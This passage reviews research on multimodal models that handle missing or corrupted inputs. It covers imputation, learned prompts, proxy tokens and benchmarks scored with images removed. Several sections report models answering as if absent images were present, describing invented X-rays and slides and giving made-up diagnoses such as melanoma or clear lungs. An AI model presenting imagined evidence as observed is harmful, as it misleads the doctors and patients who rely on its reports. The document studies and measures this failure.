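| MM-IMDb | 56.2 | 47.2 | 55.2 | 89% |
| IU X-ray | 57.0 | 31.5 | 46.3 | 58% |
| Sarcasm | 62.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 10% |

These percentages measure something different from those for OneLLM. Ke and colleagues removed inputs from the training data, filled the gaps using a method that needs no training, and then retrained the classifier on the completed data. Their results can help an operator prepare an incomplete archive for training, but they don't show how a finished model would handle a patient whose X-ray is missing.

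The scores on COCO and MM-IMDb also rise slightly as more data goes missing. On MM-IMDb, the completed data gave 54.7 with 30% of the examples incomplete, 54.9 with 50% and 55.2 with 70%. Recovering lost inputs cannot explain the rise, because more was missing each time. Ke and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data helps the classifier, as extra training examples often do. The generated inputs became less similar to the real ones as the scores rose.

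For X-rays, the instructions to the language model matter a great deal. They tell it to act as an experienced radiologist, give it example pairs of X-rays and reports, and ask for a structured analysis. Without these instructions, the F1 score at a 70% missing rate fell by 17.5 points to 28.8, lower than if the missing data had been left out. On MM-IMDb, removing the instructions lowered the score by only 1.3 points. The model presumably needs less help with films, which are common in its training data.

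The structured analysis also includes a possible diagnosis, chosen from 14 options that range from pneumonia to fracture. The categories in the final test appear to be subdivisions of the same 14. The language model therefore makes its own diagnosis from the remaining input, and that diagnosis shapes the substitute used to train the classifier. If the report is available and mentions fluid on the left lung, the generated X-ray will probably show some. If the report is vague, the generated X-ray may show the model's guess, which a doctor could mistake for evidence.

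Generating five candidates took 40 seconds, compared with seven seconds for one. The extra time was worthwhile for X-rays, where a single candidate lowered the F1 score by 8.5 points. Going from five candidates to 15 took another 92 seconds and added 0.1 points.

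## The view that models must be trained on incomplete inputs

A status line can indicate that the X-ray is missing, but a model trained only on complete examples has had no practice answering without one. Supporters of training argue that written instructions are too weak to make up for this, and that the model, or a small component added to it, must learn from incomplete examples. The SNLI-VE results partly support this view, since retraining recovered much of the avoidable loss.

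Lee and colleagues credit Ma and colleagues (2022) with pioneering work on this problem. Ma and colleagues measured how sensitive vision-language models are to missing text or images, then trained a model on several tasks at once, with a special token for cases such as text-only input. Their method updates the whole model, which takes a lot of computation for large models, so later researchers have mostly trained a much smaller set of parameters.

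### One set of vectors for each pattern

Lee and colleagues froze all 113 million weights of ViLT, a vision-language model from 2021. In MM-IMDb, the film-genre test, each film has both a poster and a plot, only a poster, or only a plot, and each case has its own set of learned prompts. When the poster is missing, the system supplies a blank image and adds the "text only" prompts.

A set has 16 vectors for each of the model's first six layers, so three sets contain 3 × 6 × 16 = 288 vectors. Each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of about 221,000, or 0.2% of the model's size. Training adjusts these numbers and a small classifier to improve predictions on labeled examples. The frozen model processes the added vectors together with the words and image patches, so the vectors can change how it uses both. They work best in the early layers, perhaps because the model hasn't yet mixed the two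 inputs thoroughly.

The table compares this system with one that trains only the classifier. In both training and testing, 70% of the examples were incomplete. The scores are F1 for MM-IMDb, accuracy for Food-101 (naming a dish), and AUROC for Hateful Memes, where guessing scores 50.

| Test | Missing input | Classifier only | With learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | Text | 35.13 | 39.22 |
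| MM-IMDb | Image | 37.73 | 46.30 |
| MM-IMDb | Either | 36.26 | 42.66 |
| Food-101 | Text | 66.29 | 74.53 |
| Food-101 | Image | 76.66 | 86.18 |
| Food-101 | Either | 69.25 | 79.08 |
| Hateful Memes | Text | 60.78 | 59.11 |
| Hateful Memes | Image | 61.64 | 63.06 |
| Hateful Memes | Either | 62.48 | 66.07 |

Training all of ViLT gave a score of 46.45 on MM-IMDb with either input missing. The learned prompts achieved 63% of the gain from full training with very few trained parameters. Adding the same number of parameters to the classifier barely raised the score, so the position of the prompts inside the model seems to matter.

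It is less clear that the model benefits from a separate set of prompts for each pattern of missing inputs. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Latent Prompts for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities*, compared Lee's method with CoOp, which learns prompts without regard to what is missing. Both used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and both trained on incomplete examples. On Food-101, separate sets raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.3 points over CoOp. With 70% of the examples incomplete, CoOp was about six points better than the plain CLIP baseline reported in Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Buffer Replay Enhances the Robustness of Multimodal Learning Under Missing-Modality*. Most of the gain therefore came from training any prompts at all, and some of it probably came from learning to recognize food, which would help with complete examples too.

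Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not recover the missing information", which is what the ceiling A* would lead one to expect.

### Patterns that training left out

With M kinds of input, this method needs a set of prompts for each of the 2^M − 1 patterns, so the number of sets grows exponentially. Lee and colleagues give the number as M² − 1 and call the growth quadratic. Their formula is right for two inputs but gives one set too many for three.

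*Towards Robust Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities* (Jang, Wang and Kim, 2023) reduces the number of sets to M by giving each kind of input its own prompt. An example with only text gets the text prompt, and a complete example gets the sum of the text and image prompts. An extra term in the training objective penalizes similarity between the two prompts so that they don't learn the same thing.

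This design also helps when the test data contain a pattern of missing inputs that the training data did not. If every training example has a photograph but 70% lack text, Lee's "text only" set is never trained, while Jang's text prompt still learns from the 30% that have text.

*Enhancing Multimodal Model Robustness Under Missing Modalities via Memory-Driven Prompt Learning* (Zhao, Xi and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) addresses the same weakness with a more elaborate system. The system keeps a "memory" of 16 trained prompts for each kind of input. For each example, it mixes the five prompts that best match the input's vectors. It also trains one shared prompt, which small networks adapt to text and to images.

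The table shows Food-101 accuracy for every combination of training and test patterns, again with 70% of examples incomplete. The figures for Lee's prompts come from Zhao's tests, and Jang's come from a separate set of runs.

| Missing in training | Missing in test | Lee | Jang | Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 74.25 | 73.77 | 75.15 |
| Text | Image | 27.82 | 57.22 | 80.81 |
| Text | Either | 51.17 | 65.13 | 78.11 |
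| Image | Text | 29.68 | 56.87 | 60.63 |
| Image | Image | 86.30 | 86.34 | 86.52 |
| Image | Either | 57.93 | 71.88 | 74.07 |
| Either | Text | 72.24 | 71.58 | 72.39 |
| Either | Image | 85.91 | 85.91 | 86.12 |
| Either | Either | 79.11 | 78.89 | 79.76 |
| Average | | 62.71 | 71.95 | 77.06 |

Zhao and colleagues report as a headline result that the average rises from 62.71% to 77.06%. The four rows where the test includes a pattern absent from training account for 98% of this rise. When training and test patterns match, the gain is about 0.6 points.

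Lee's prompts fail almost completely on unseen patterns. In the second row, 30% of the test examples are complete. If the system gets about 90% of those right, they account for 27 of its 27.82 points, so it must get nearly every text-only example wrong. Jang and colleagues scored a similar 27.46 in their own run of Lee's method. Their baseline without learned prompts scored 43.67, so using untrained vectors was worse than using none.

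Training on the right patterns of missing inputs helps more than using a more sophisticated prompt. Lee's prompts scored 85.91 on the test without images after training in which either input could be missing, while Zhao's scored 80.81 after training that always included images. Anyone with complete examples can create the other patterns by randomly deleting inputs during training, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their tests.

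Jang and colleagues write that they trained all of ViLT for their baseline, which would make it a test of full retraining. But its scores are very close to those of Lee's frozen model (36.54 and 36.26 on MM-IMDb with either input missing), and about ten points lower than Lee's result for full training. The baseline is therefore probably little evidence of how learned prompts compare with retraining done well.

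### Learning a substitute

A trained component can also predict what the missing input would have contributed. In *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025) use separate frozen encoders for images and text, each of which produces a summary vector. They add a "proxy token" to the image encoder and train it to match the text encoder's summary vector. They also add one to the text encoder and train it to match the image encoder's summary vector. If the text is missing at test time, the image encoder's proxy token replaces the text encoder's summary vector.

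The training objective has two parts:

L = L_task + 0.2 × L_align

L_task measures errors in the final prediction, and L_align is the mean squared difference between each proxy and the vector it should match. The system can compute L_align only on complete examples. The system trains 0.27 million of its 195.5 million parameters, including small adjustments to the encoders' weights known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

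Minimizing a squared difference moves a prediction towards an average. For a photo of a curry, the best proxy is the average summary of the texts that accompany such photos. Like the retrieved videos in MissRAG, this proxy represents only what is typical.

Reza's system still loses much less accuracy than many others when an input is missing. On Food-101 it scored 94.47% with both inputs, 85.31% without images and 75.66% without text. QMF, a method from 2023, did nearly as well with both inputs (92.87%) but fell to 45.74% without text. Part of that drop must have been avoidable, since Reza's system identified about three-quarters of the dishes from the photographs alone.

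Zhu and colleagues save vectors from the early layers and add them again in later ones, in case the model has lost useful detail in between. On Food-101 with 70% of the texts missing, this raised accuracy from 70.42% for plain CLIP to 80.40%. Their comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. They list the same Food-101 scores for Lee's method at that missing rate as Lee and colleagues published for ViLT, so some of the difference may come from using CLIP. Reza's system likewise has stronger encoders than most of the prompt methods it beats on MM-IMDb.

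Chen and Guo take the opposite approach from Zhao. They argue that prompts chosen to suit each example become unreliable when most examples are incomplete, because the system must choose them using only part of the input. Their "latent prompts" depend on which inputs are missing but never on what the remaining inputs contain. The image and text prompts exchange information during training. On Food-101, their method beat the best earlier method in all nine conditions, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, with the largest gain when 90% of the texts were missing.

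Prompts that are the same for every example with the same pattern of missing inputs can only help the classifier use the inputs that remain, although Chen and Guo describe theirs as approximating the missing information.

On Hateful Memes, the method scored nearly the same with 50% of the texts missing (70.84) as with 90% missing (70.90). This may be due more to memes than to the method, since a meme's words are usually printed on the picture and remain there when the text input is deleted.

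### Why classifiers are poor evidence about written prompts

In this research, ViLT and CLIP choose from a fixed list of labels and don't write answers or follow instructions. Telling CLIP in words that the photograph is missing would only give it an odd caption to process. The results therefore show that trained vectors can help a small classifier, but they aren't evidence about what a written prompt does for a chat model. Chen and Guo note that they didn't test large foundation models or more than two kinds of input.

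The BLIP-2 tests by Sui and colleagues are a little more relevant because BLIP-2 includes a language model, although they attached a classifier to it. Besides full retraining, they tried two remedies that needed less computation. One used LoRA to adjust a single layer. The other edited the same layer mathematically to move its main input directions towards those of a matching text-only model. The table gives changes in F1 on SNLI-VE.

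| Model | Remedy | Without images | With both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion with cross-attention | Full retraining | +13.57 | −0.94 |
| | LoRA, one layer | +6.02 | −1.62 |
| | Edit, one layer | +8.06 | −0.11 |
| CLIP | Full retraining | +2.16 | −1.40 |
| | LoRA, one layer | +1.03 | −3.66 |
| | Edit, one layer | +1.43 | −0.97 |
| BLIP-2 | Full retraining | +4.41 | −0.53 |
| | LoRA, one layer | +0.26 | −0.68 |
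| | Edit, one layer | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The lightweight remedies barely helped BLIP-2. Sui and colleagues suggest that its dependence on images may be spread over many layers, whereas the fusion model combines its inputs in one place. If larger multimodal language models are like BLIP-2, the good results from small additions to small classifiers may not carry over to them. Retraining was also quick here (51 minutes for BLIP-2) only because these models are small by current standards.

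### A written prompt against training on the same models

The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns conflicting inputs. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a written prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models that write their own answers.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote questions that matched photographs so that each one assumed something false about the picture. For example, one question asks for the color of the ball in a photo of a dog surfing. The photo has no ball, and a model answering the question should say so. Other questions mention a real object but give it the wrong property or place. Human annotators checked the results, which came to about 18,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

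The written prompt, "Please check if the image contains mentioned information and answer the question", came before the question. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce the reference answers for 10,000 examples. In reinforcement learning, a model wrote its own answers to 1,000 examples and received a reward of +1 if an answer agreed with the reference and −1 if it didn't.

The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the false assumption, as judged by GPT-4o, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge, but the same model had provided the rewards in reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o is the more independent judge.

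| Model | No remedy | Written prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.00 | 56.95 | | |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.55 | 69.50 | 70.33 | 57.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.60 | 84.70 | 52.28 | 29.78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.00 | 50.00 | 42.83 | 31.27 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.55 | 59.95 | 32.78 | 16.78 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.95 | 37.35 | 32.02 | 20.45 |

Reinforcement learning produced the lowest rate for all five models that Zhang and colleagues trained. The prompt clearly helped two of the six models, made almost no difference to three, and raised the smallest model's rate by 19 points. That model's rate rose similarly when Llama was the judge, from 46.55% to 62.10%.

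The small model's overall quality score nevertheless rose with the prompt, from 2.26 to 2.40 out of 4. Perhaps many of its original answers were too poor or irrelevant to count as hallucinations, and the prompt produced better answers that more often accepted the false assumption. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the rise, and say only that a prompt's effect depends heavily on the model.

For the two models it helped, the prompt achieved about two thirds of the reduction from fine-tuning, with no training data. GPT-4o also scored the prompted answers slightly higher in quality than the fine-tuned ones (2.69 against 2.44 for LLaVA-NeXT, and 2.80 against 2.74 for Qwen2-VL-7B). So the results support reinforcement learning much more clearly than they support training in general.

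They also don't show how well the best possible prompt would work. Zhang and colleagues tried a single short instruction on models from 2023 and 2024, while each training method used at least 1,000 examples. The training examples all contained a false assumption and came from the same process as the test, so a model could score perfectly by learning to reject the assumption in every question. Qwen2-VL-7B probably didn't learn to do this, because its scores on most ordinary benchmarks hardly changed after training.

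### How far conflict resembles corruption

Someone who asks about a ball that isn't in the image, or about an X-ray that failed to upload, assumes the model has visual evidence that it doesn't have, and the model can go wrong by answering from the words alone. A damaged input can also create a real conflict, for example when a captioning model misreads a blurred scan and the caption contradicts the doctor's notes.

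The two cases differ in how much information the model still has. The photo of the surfing dog is intact and shows that there is no ball. A model that read it perfectly would answer nearly every question correctly, so a written prompt could in principle remove the whole problem. When the X-ray is missing, neither prompting nor training can fully solve the problem.

Conflict should therefore be an easier case for prompting than corruption, but the prompt still failed on four of the six models. This weakens the case for relying on a written prompt when information really is missing, at least with models of that generation. The result is weaker evidence that training would help with damaged inputs, because the trained models mostly learned to compare a question with a clear picture, which is a different skill from interpreting a blurred one.

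### What training requires

Training requires access to the weights, or at least to the model's internal vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o only with the prompt.

An operator also needs labeled examples. A hospital that has X-rays with notes and known diagnoses can create incomplete examples simply by deleting the X-rays. Reza's method also needs some complete pairs, because its proxies are trained on them. This would be harder for a hospital whose archive is already missing many of these records.

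Training can damage a model's other abilities. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on the general image test MMBench after fine-tuning, and about three quarters of its score on two other tests after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning it began to write long, repetitive answers, and its hallucination rate had a standard deviation of 18 points across runs. The other models trained more smoothly, though Zhang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning short because longer training caused models to collapse. An operator would have to test the trained model on all its other tasks before using it.

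The hardest requirement is training on the right kinds of damage. Inputs can be missing in only a few patterns, three for text and images, and random deletion covers them all. But there is no complete list of the ways an input can be corrupted. Saxena and colleagues used 133 settings for images alone, and a real scanner may fail in a way that none of them covers. The learned-prompt studies all removed inputs completely, and Tsai and colleagues trained on the same kind of damaged text that they tested on, so neither shows whether training on one kind of damage protects against another.

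## The view that accuracy without the input is guessing

Text conversion, substitutes and training all aim to keep a model's score up when an input is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) treats a high score without the input as a warning sign. If a model still answers most questions about X-rays correctly without the X-rays, its answers must come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge or having seen the test during training. The share of the score that a model retains without the input would then mostly measure how easy the test is to guess, and a prompt that raises the score without the image might only improve the model's guessing.

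### Confident answers about absent images

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that the models never receive. The questions are split evenly among 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates and paintings. The models got each question as plain text, with no system message and no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

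The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages, in which a model makes up the picture itself, from ordinary hallucinations, in which it adds a false detail to a real picture.

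The judge's rule is broader than this definition. If a model were asked what language a newspaper is in, with the image missing, and answered only "Spanish", the judge would count the answer as a mirage, although the model described nothing. The rate therefore mostly measures how often a model's answer does not mention that the image is missing.

The judge can also be wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked a version of it against human labels, using answers about blank or mismatched images. The judge caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 48% of the mirages it flagged. Many of these false alarms may come from mismatched images, which Phantom-0 doesn't use, so the judge probably inflates Phantom-0's mirage rate less than these figures suggest.

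Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard line from multimodal testing, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A note that the message had one attachment also raised the rates, including in the companies' consumer apps, which otherwise report a missing image more often than the same models do through an API. Ahmed and colleagues found that instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images from 45% to 90%.

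A hospital's software may well add lines of this sort to every request, because they improve answers when the X-ray does arrive.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. These diagnoses included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that would call for urgent treatment.

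The prompt probably encouraged this. It stated that one image was attached, called it "my" scan and asked for a final diagnosis. People who ask for a diagnosis have usually had the scan for a reason. An invented image can also be falsely reassuring. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported clear lungs with no fluid around them, which could be the more dangerous mistake for the doctor whose X-ray failed to upload.

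*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) used nearly the same prompt on three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each had to fill in a form whose diagnosis field could be left empty. When the prompt contained no details about the patient, Claude left the field empty in all 300 attempts, and Gemini did so in at least 94% of attempts for each kind of image. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in 11% of requests about a chest X-ray and 19% of those about a skin mole. These rates are far lower than Asadi's, but Vohra warns against comparing them with earlier results because the form may change how a model behaves.

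Adding one sentence about the patient greatly changed the results. When the request included "I am a 65-year-old white man", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 requests about a mole. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 chest X-ray requests from 32-year-old Black men and 77 of 100 from 32-year-old Black women. Gemini still almost always declined.

### Six benchmarks with the images removed

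Asadi and colleagues tested how much benchmark scores depend on images. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine), MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), and Video-MMMU and Video-MME (both video). Each model answered every question with the images and again without them. The prompt stayed the same, so it still included the instruction to answer from an image.

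The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts. Guessing would score 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options, and 25% on this four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

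| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Retained share | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |
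| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions (43.8%) correctly without images. It scored 61.5% with images, so it kept 71% of its accuracy without them. Subtracting 20 points from both scores to account for guessing leaves 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%, which is still a lot for a test of microscopy images.

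Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three tests and the lowest score without them. It may rely more on images than the other two models, or it may have declined to answer more often when it had none.

Its counts also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that for every combination of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained about 37 points from them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro's retained share averages 50% on the three tests, so the other three would have to average about 90% for its overall average to reach the reported range. Perhaps the counts come from a different run.

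Even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence, because the score without images includes lucky guesses. Random guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no test. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would fit the claim, even though it had got nothing from the text.

### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to guess as well as it could. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every X-ray removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test, the model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

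A model this small is very unlikely to know more medicine than a radiologist, but it had trained on 100,000 of ReXVQA's questions and learned how they and their answers go together. The radiologists had not had that practice. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who reads X-rays better, but it does show that many of the answers can be predicted from the text, so the ceiling A* for a reader without the X-rays is high on this test. Asadi and colleagues suspect that language models leave patterns in the questions they help to write.

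Models may still use the X-rays even when a high score is possible without them. Ahmed and colleagues gave 500 ReXVQA questions to five models that they had not trained for the test. The models averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them.

### Telling GPT-5.1 to guess

Pipoli and colleagues found that telling OneLLM what was missing usually raised its score. Asadi and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.1. They gave it questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without the images, using two versions of the prompt. The first was written as if the images were attached. The second added that the image had been removed, and told the model to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge" and give its reason.

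Accuracy was lower on all three tests with the prompt stating that the input was missing than with the prompt that concealed this. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the concealing prompt gave higher accuracy in 23, lower in five and the same in two. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Neither prompt contained any information about the image's contents, so A* was the same for both. The drop in accuracy means GPT-5.1 used the text less when the prompt indicated that the image was missing.

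Asadi and colleagues explain this with two modes of answering. In the guessing mode, the model answers conservatively and relies on obvious clues. In the mirage mode, it behaves as if it had an image, and as it makes one up, it uses hidden patterns that it would otherwise not use. Some of these patterns may come from the benchmarks themselves. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned the usual patterns of such tests.

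Simpler explanations fit the result equally well. For example, a model that recognizes that the image is missing may hedge or decline more often, and a declined answer scores zero even if the model's guess would probably have been right. The prompt still required exactly one option, which would have made this less common but may not have prevented it.

The wording could also be the cause. Besides the notice that the image is missing, the added sentences include requests for a guess and a reason, and a reference to the model's "knowledge". That reference may steer the model towards textbook facts and away from clues in the answer options. The added sentences also contradict the rest of the prompt, which still includes the instruction to answer from the image. OneLLM's accuracy changed by up to three points when Pipoli and colleagues moved a truthful message to another part of the prompt without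 rewording it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding only the statement that the image is missing, or only the request for a reason. Asadi and colleagues compared just the two prompts, on one model, and acknowledge that their account of what happens inside the model is an inference.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They labeled an answer given with an image "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognize these answers from the model's internal activity. The best probes, which compared matched pairs of answers to nearly identical questions, were right 96% to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD but only 71% to 76% of the time on MedXpertQA.

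Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in a mirage, the model sometimes builds an internal stand-in for the image and sometimes answers directly from clues in the text. If so, cleaning up the questions would remove the clues but not the stand-ins. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. Their label is also imperfect, because it would count a model as mirage-like if it read the X-ray correctly but could have guessed the same answer from the question.

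### What training rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way multimodal models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores images has a higher training loss, by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly penalizes a model for ignoring the image.

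Training data also rarely include a question whose image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, as estimated from the training data. The formula suggests that imagining an image and guessing from text are more similar than they seem. If p̂ were accurate, the right-hand side would be the true probability of each answer given only the text. A model that chose the most probable answer would then be the perfect reader used to define A*.

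In practice, p̂ is probably inaccurate, because people tend to publish images that show something noteworthy. Published scans show tumors more often than a hospital's daily scans do. Ahmed and colleagues think this explains why invented findings are biased towards disease.

Their experiments test the effect of training more directly than they test this formula. They first gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B ordinary fine-tuning, on questions with matching images. Its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images rose from 45% to 96%, while its accuracy with real images rose from 49% to 56%. When they added blank and mismatched images to the training data, each with a reply that declined to answer, the mirage rate fell to 6%. But the model then also declined 22% of the questions that had a good image, up from 2%.

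### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean as a fairer way to test models. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. If any model gets a question right, B-Clean drops that question for all of them. The models then answer the remaining questions with images.

Asadi and colleagues applied this to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models. About a quarter of each test remained: 240 questions from MicroVQA, 514 from MedXpertQA-MM and 428 from MMMU-Pro. The table gives the models' accuracy with images before and after the other questions were removed.

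| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 MicroVQA questions correctly, while random guessing would average about 48, or 20%. Bad luck could just about explain the gap, but the way B-Clean selects questions is a more likely cause.

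B-Clean keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. The text of many of these questions probably suggests a wrong option, which the model may choose again when it has the image. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question could score 43.8% on the full test, but it would score zero on the questions B-Clean keeps.

The procedure also discards evidence that a model uses its images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and B-Clean dropped all but 37 of them. On the dropped questions, GPT-5.1 therefore gave about 604 correct answers with images, compared with 456 without. It got at least 148 of these questions right only when it had the image, and B-Clean dropped them because one of the Gemini models had answered them without it.

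B-Clean drops many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would discard about half of a test even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five other models on ten sets of questions. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from random guessing. The models fell below that level partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing.

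Without images, the three models' correct answers on MicroVQA overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. Given each model's accuracy, B-Clean would have kept about 219 questions if the models' successes were unrelated, and it kept 240. A fixed set of giveaway questions should have produced more overlap, so the text may instead help a little with most of the questions, for instance by ruling out an option or two, leaving the models to guess among the rest. The models overlapped more on the other tests. B-Clean kept 514 questions from MedXpertQA-MM, compared with about 354 expected by chance, and 428 from MMMU-Pro, compared with about 251, so these two tests probably do contain questions that the text gives away.

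Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are meaningful only for comparing the models that took part. Even those comparisons can mislead. Models changed places on two of the tests, but their scores afterwards were within two points of each other, a gap too small to rank them reliably with about 500 questions. On MicroVQA, the two Gemini models have almost equal B-Clean scores, yet images added 37 points to the newer model's score on the full test and only 19 to the older one's. Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting this difference between scores with and without images, which uses every question rather than a filtered set.

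The MMMU-Pro results may be the most informative in the table. All three models scored between 67% and 73% on questions that none of them could answer without the image, so they must have been using the images.

### Earlier filters and later tests

Researchers have worried about guessable questions since at least 2017, when work cited by Asadi and colleagues rebuilt a dataset to make its images matter more. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could solve, and MicroVQA found and removed shortcuts using prompts that asked a model to guess. GPT-5.1 still scored well above chance on both without images. Newer models may be better at guessing than the models used to filter the questions, or they may have seen the questions in training, since both tests are public. If GPT-5.1 is typical, filtering with a prompt that asks for a guess will miss some questions that a model can answer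 without the image.

Other groups have found that models keep similar shares of their scores without images. Saxena and colleagues tested nine small open models, which kept an average of 67% of their MMMU-Pro score, close to GPT-5.1's 63%. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table shows average accuracy on seven of their ten question sets, and how often the models answered without mentioning the missing image.

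| Questions about | Without image | With image | Retained share | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 11% | 33% |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 13% | 39% |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% | 39% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 82% | 75% |
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 95% | 80% |
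| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 95% | 86% |

The models answered without an image much less often on questions that involve reading a sign or an invoice, where the image is essential. Most of this difference tracks the format of the questions. The last three sets are multiple choice, so a guess has a fair chance of being right and the options supply extra clues, whereas the first three are almost entirely open-ended. The scores are only rough because GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions without images, and a length limit cut off some of the longer answers.

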